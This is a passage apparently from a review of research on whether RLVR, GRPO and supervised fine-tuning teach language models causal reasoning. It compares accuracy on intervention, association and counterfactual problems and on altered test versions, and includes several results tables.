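The 3-billion-parameter model had rarely succeeded at summing variables out, and after RLVR it mostly stopped trying. The share of its intervention traces with no summing rose from 36% to 80%. About half of the intervention test problems have at most two relevant variables, and their answers are either trivial or printed in the prompt. The model's accuracy on these problems rose from 24% to 90%, but its accuracy on problems with three or four relevant variables fell from 10% to 9%. RLVR therefore strengthened a shortcut that works on the easiest problems, and the model guessed on the rest.

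On counterfactual problems, the models never tried the standard method of building two linked copies of the graph, one for what happened and one for what would have happened. Explaining this method in the prompt didn't help. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) suggests that models do poorly on counterfactuals because their training data mostly covers questions about what is actually the case.

The models couldn't infer probabilities backwards through a large graph and then calculate forwards again, and this may have been a bigger obstacle than the idea of a counterfactual. Lu and colleagues also tested them on 790 small counterfactual problems from CLadder with deterministic rules, rewritten in formal notation. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 99.0% before RLVR and 99.7% after it, and the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 67.5% to 84.9%.

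### Learning from traces instead of answers

The comparison with SFT provides little evidence about learning from reasoning traces, because the SFT data contained none. Before this training, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 89.4% on intervention problems with reasoning, well above the 69.8% it reached after SFT without reasoning. Much of RLVR's advantage may therefore come from letting the model write out its work.

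In an appendix, Lu and colleagues tested this with the 7-billion-parameter model. They sampled 32 traces from the model for each training problem, kept those with correct answers, and trained the model on them with SFT.

| Training of the 7B model | Intervention | Hardest intervention problems | Association | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, with reasoning | 51.0% | 16.1% | 18.6% | 7.3% |
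| SFT on answers | 58.2% | 16.4% | 40.4% | 15.3% |
| SFT on its own correct traces | 75.8% | 21.6% | 40.4% | 10.3% |
| RLVR | 90.4% | 58.6% | 57.4% | 13.6% |

On intervention problems, learning from traces closed more than half of the gap between SFT on answers and RLVR. It closed none of the gap on association problems and very little on the hardest intervention problems. One likely reason is that the model's first attempts at a hard problem rarely succeed, so the filter removes most of them. RLVR keeps sampling new attempts as the model improves and also trains on the wrong ones.

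RLVR usually generalised better to other levels too, but the model trained on intervention problems and tested on association problems scored 42.1% after SFT on traces and 39.7% after RLVR. The traces came from the model itself, so the experiment doesn't show what the model would have learned from a stronger teacher.

### Causal training with a teacher's traces

In *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, Chen, Chen and Lu (2026) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a teacher's traces. They trained R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on 3,500 problems about interventions and counterfactuals, which ask for a number to four decimal places as well as a yes or no. DeepSeek-R1 produced the SFT traces by rewriting a correct solution to each problem as natural reasoning. Both methods started from a copy of the model that had already had a little SFT and scored 51.0%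 on CaLM, an existing benchmark. Further SFT raised the score to 70.2%, while GRPO, the reinforcement learning method, raised it to 93.5%.

OpenAI's o3 scored 55.4%, but comparing it with the GRPO model may be unfair. In the paper's sample problem, an outcome has a probability of 0.4358 when traffic congestion is low and 0.0511 when it is high. The question is whether the outcome would have been more likely if congestion had been high instead of low. It would have been less likely, yet the published answer is "yes". If other problems follow the same convention, a model has to learn it from the training data. On this type of problem, o3 scored 30% and the GRPO model scored 90%.

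Altered versions of the test gave more useful results. In one, Chen and colleagues reworded the problems and removed the instruction that names the quantity to calculate, such as "the effect of treatment on the treated". A model that has learned to match each name to a formula will do worse when the name is missing. The starting model lost 34% of its accuracy and the SFT model 44%, while the models trained with GRPO and a similar method, PPO, lost an average of 3%. SFT on a teacher's traces made the model more dependent on the name, though the SFT model still scored slightly higher than the starting model when the name was removed.

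Another version contains only problems that require backdoor adjustment, so treating the association as the effect gives a wrong answer. The starting model scored 39.2%, the SFT model 53.9% and the GRPO model 86.5%. This is the most direct evidence that reinforcement learning can train a model out of this error, at least on problems like those it has practised. The test problems were all built the same way as the training problems, so they may share patterns like the ones in CLadder. Clarke and colleagues make a similar objection, although a pattern that predicts a yes-or-no answer wouldn't be enough to produce the exact number.

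Another version adds two true but useless conditions to each problem, like the distractors in Math500-Noop. On this version, the 14-billion-parameter model lost 6% of its accuracy after SFT and 2% after GRPO. The table gives the losses for four other models, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Without the task name, SFT | Without the task name, GRPO | With useless conditions, SFT | With useless conditions, GRPO |
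|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 35% | 6% | None | 29% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44% | 13% | 7% | 17% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 44% | 2% | 6% | 4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 30% | 5% | 6% | 5% |

GRPO made every model less dependent on the task name than SFT did. With useless conditions, it had at most a small advantage over SFT in the three stronger models and did worse in the two weaker ones. Mistral-7B even scored lower with these conditions after GRPO (36.3%) than after SFT (42.1%).

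GRPO also sampled several attempts at each problem, while SFT used one trace. More traces mostly closed the gap in Hou and colleagues' mathematics experiment, but Chen and colleagues didn't test whether they would do so here.
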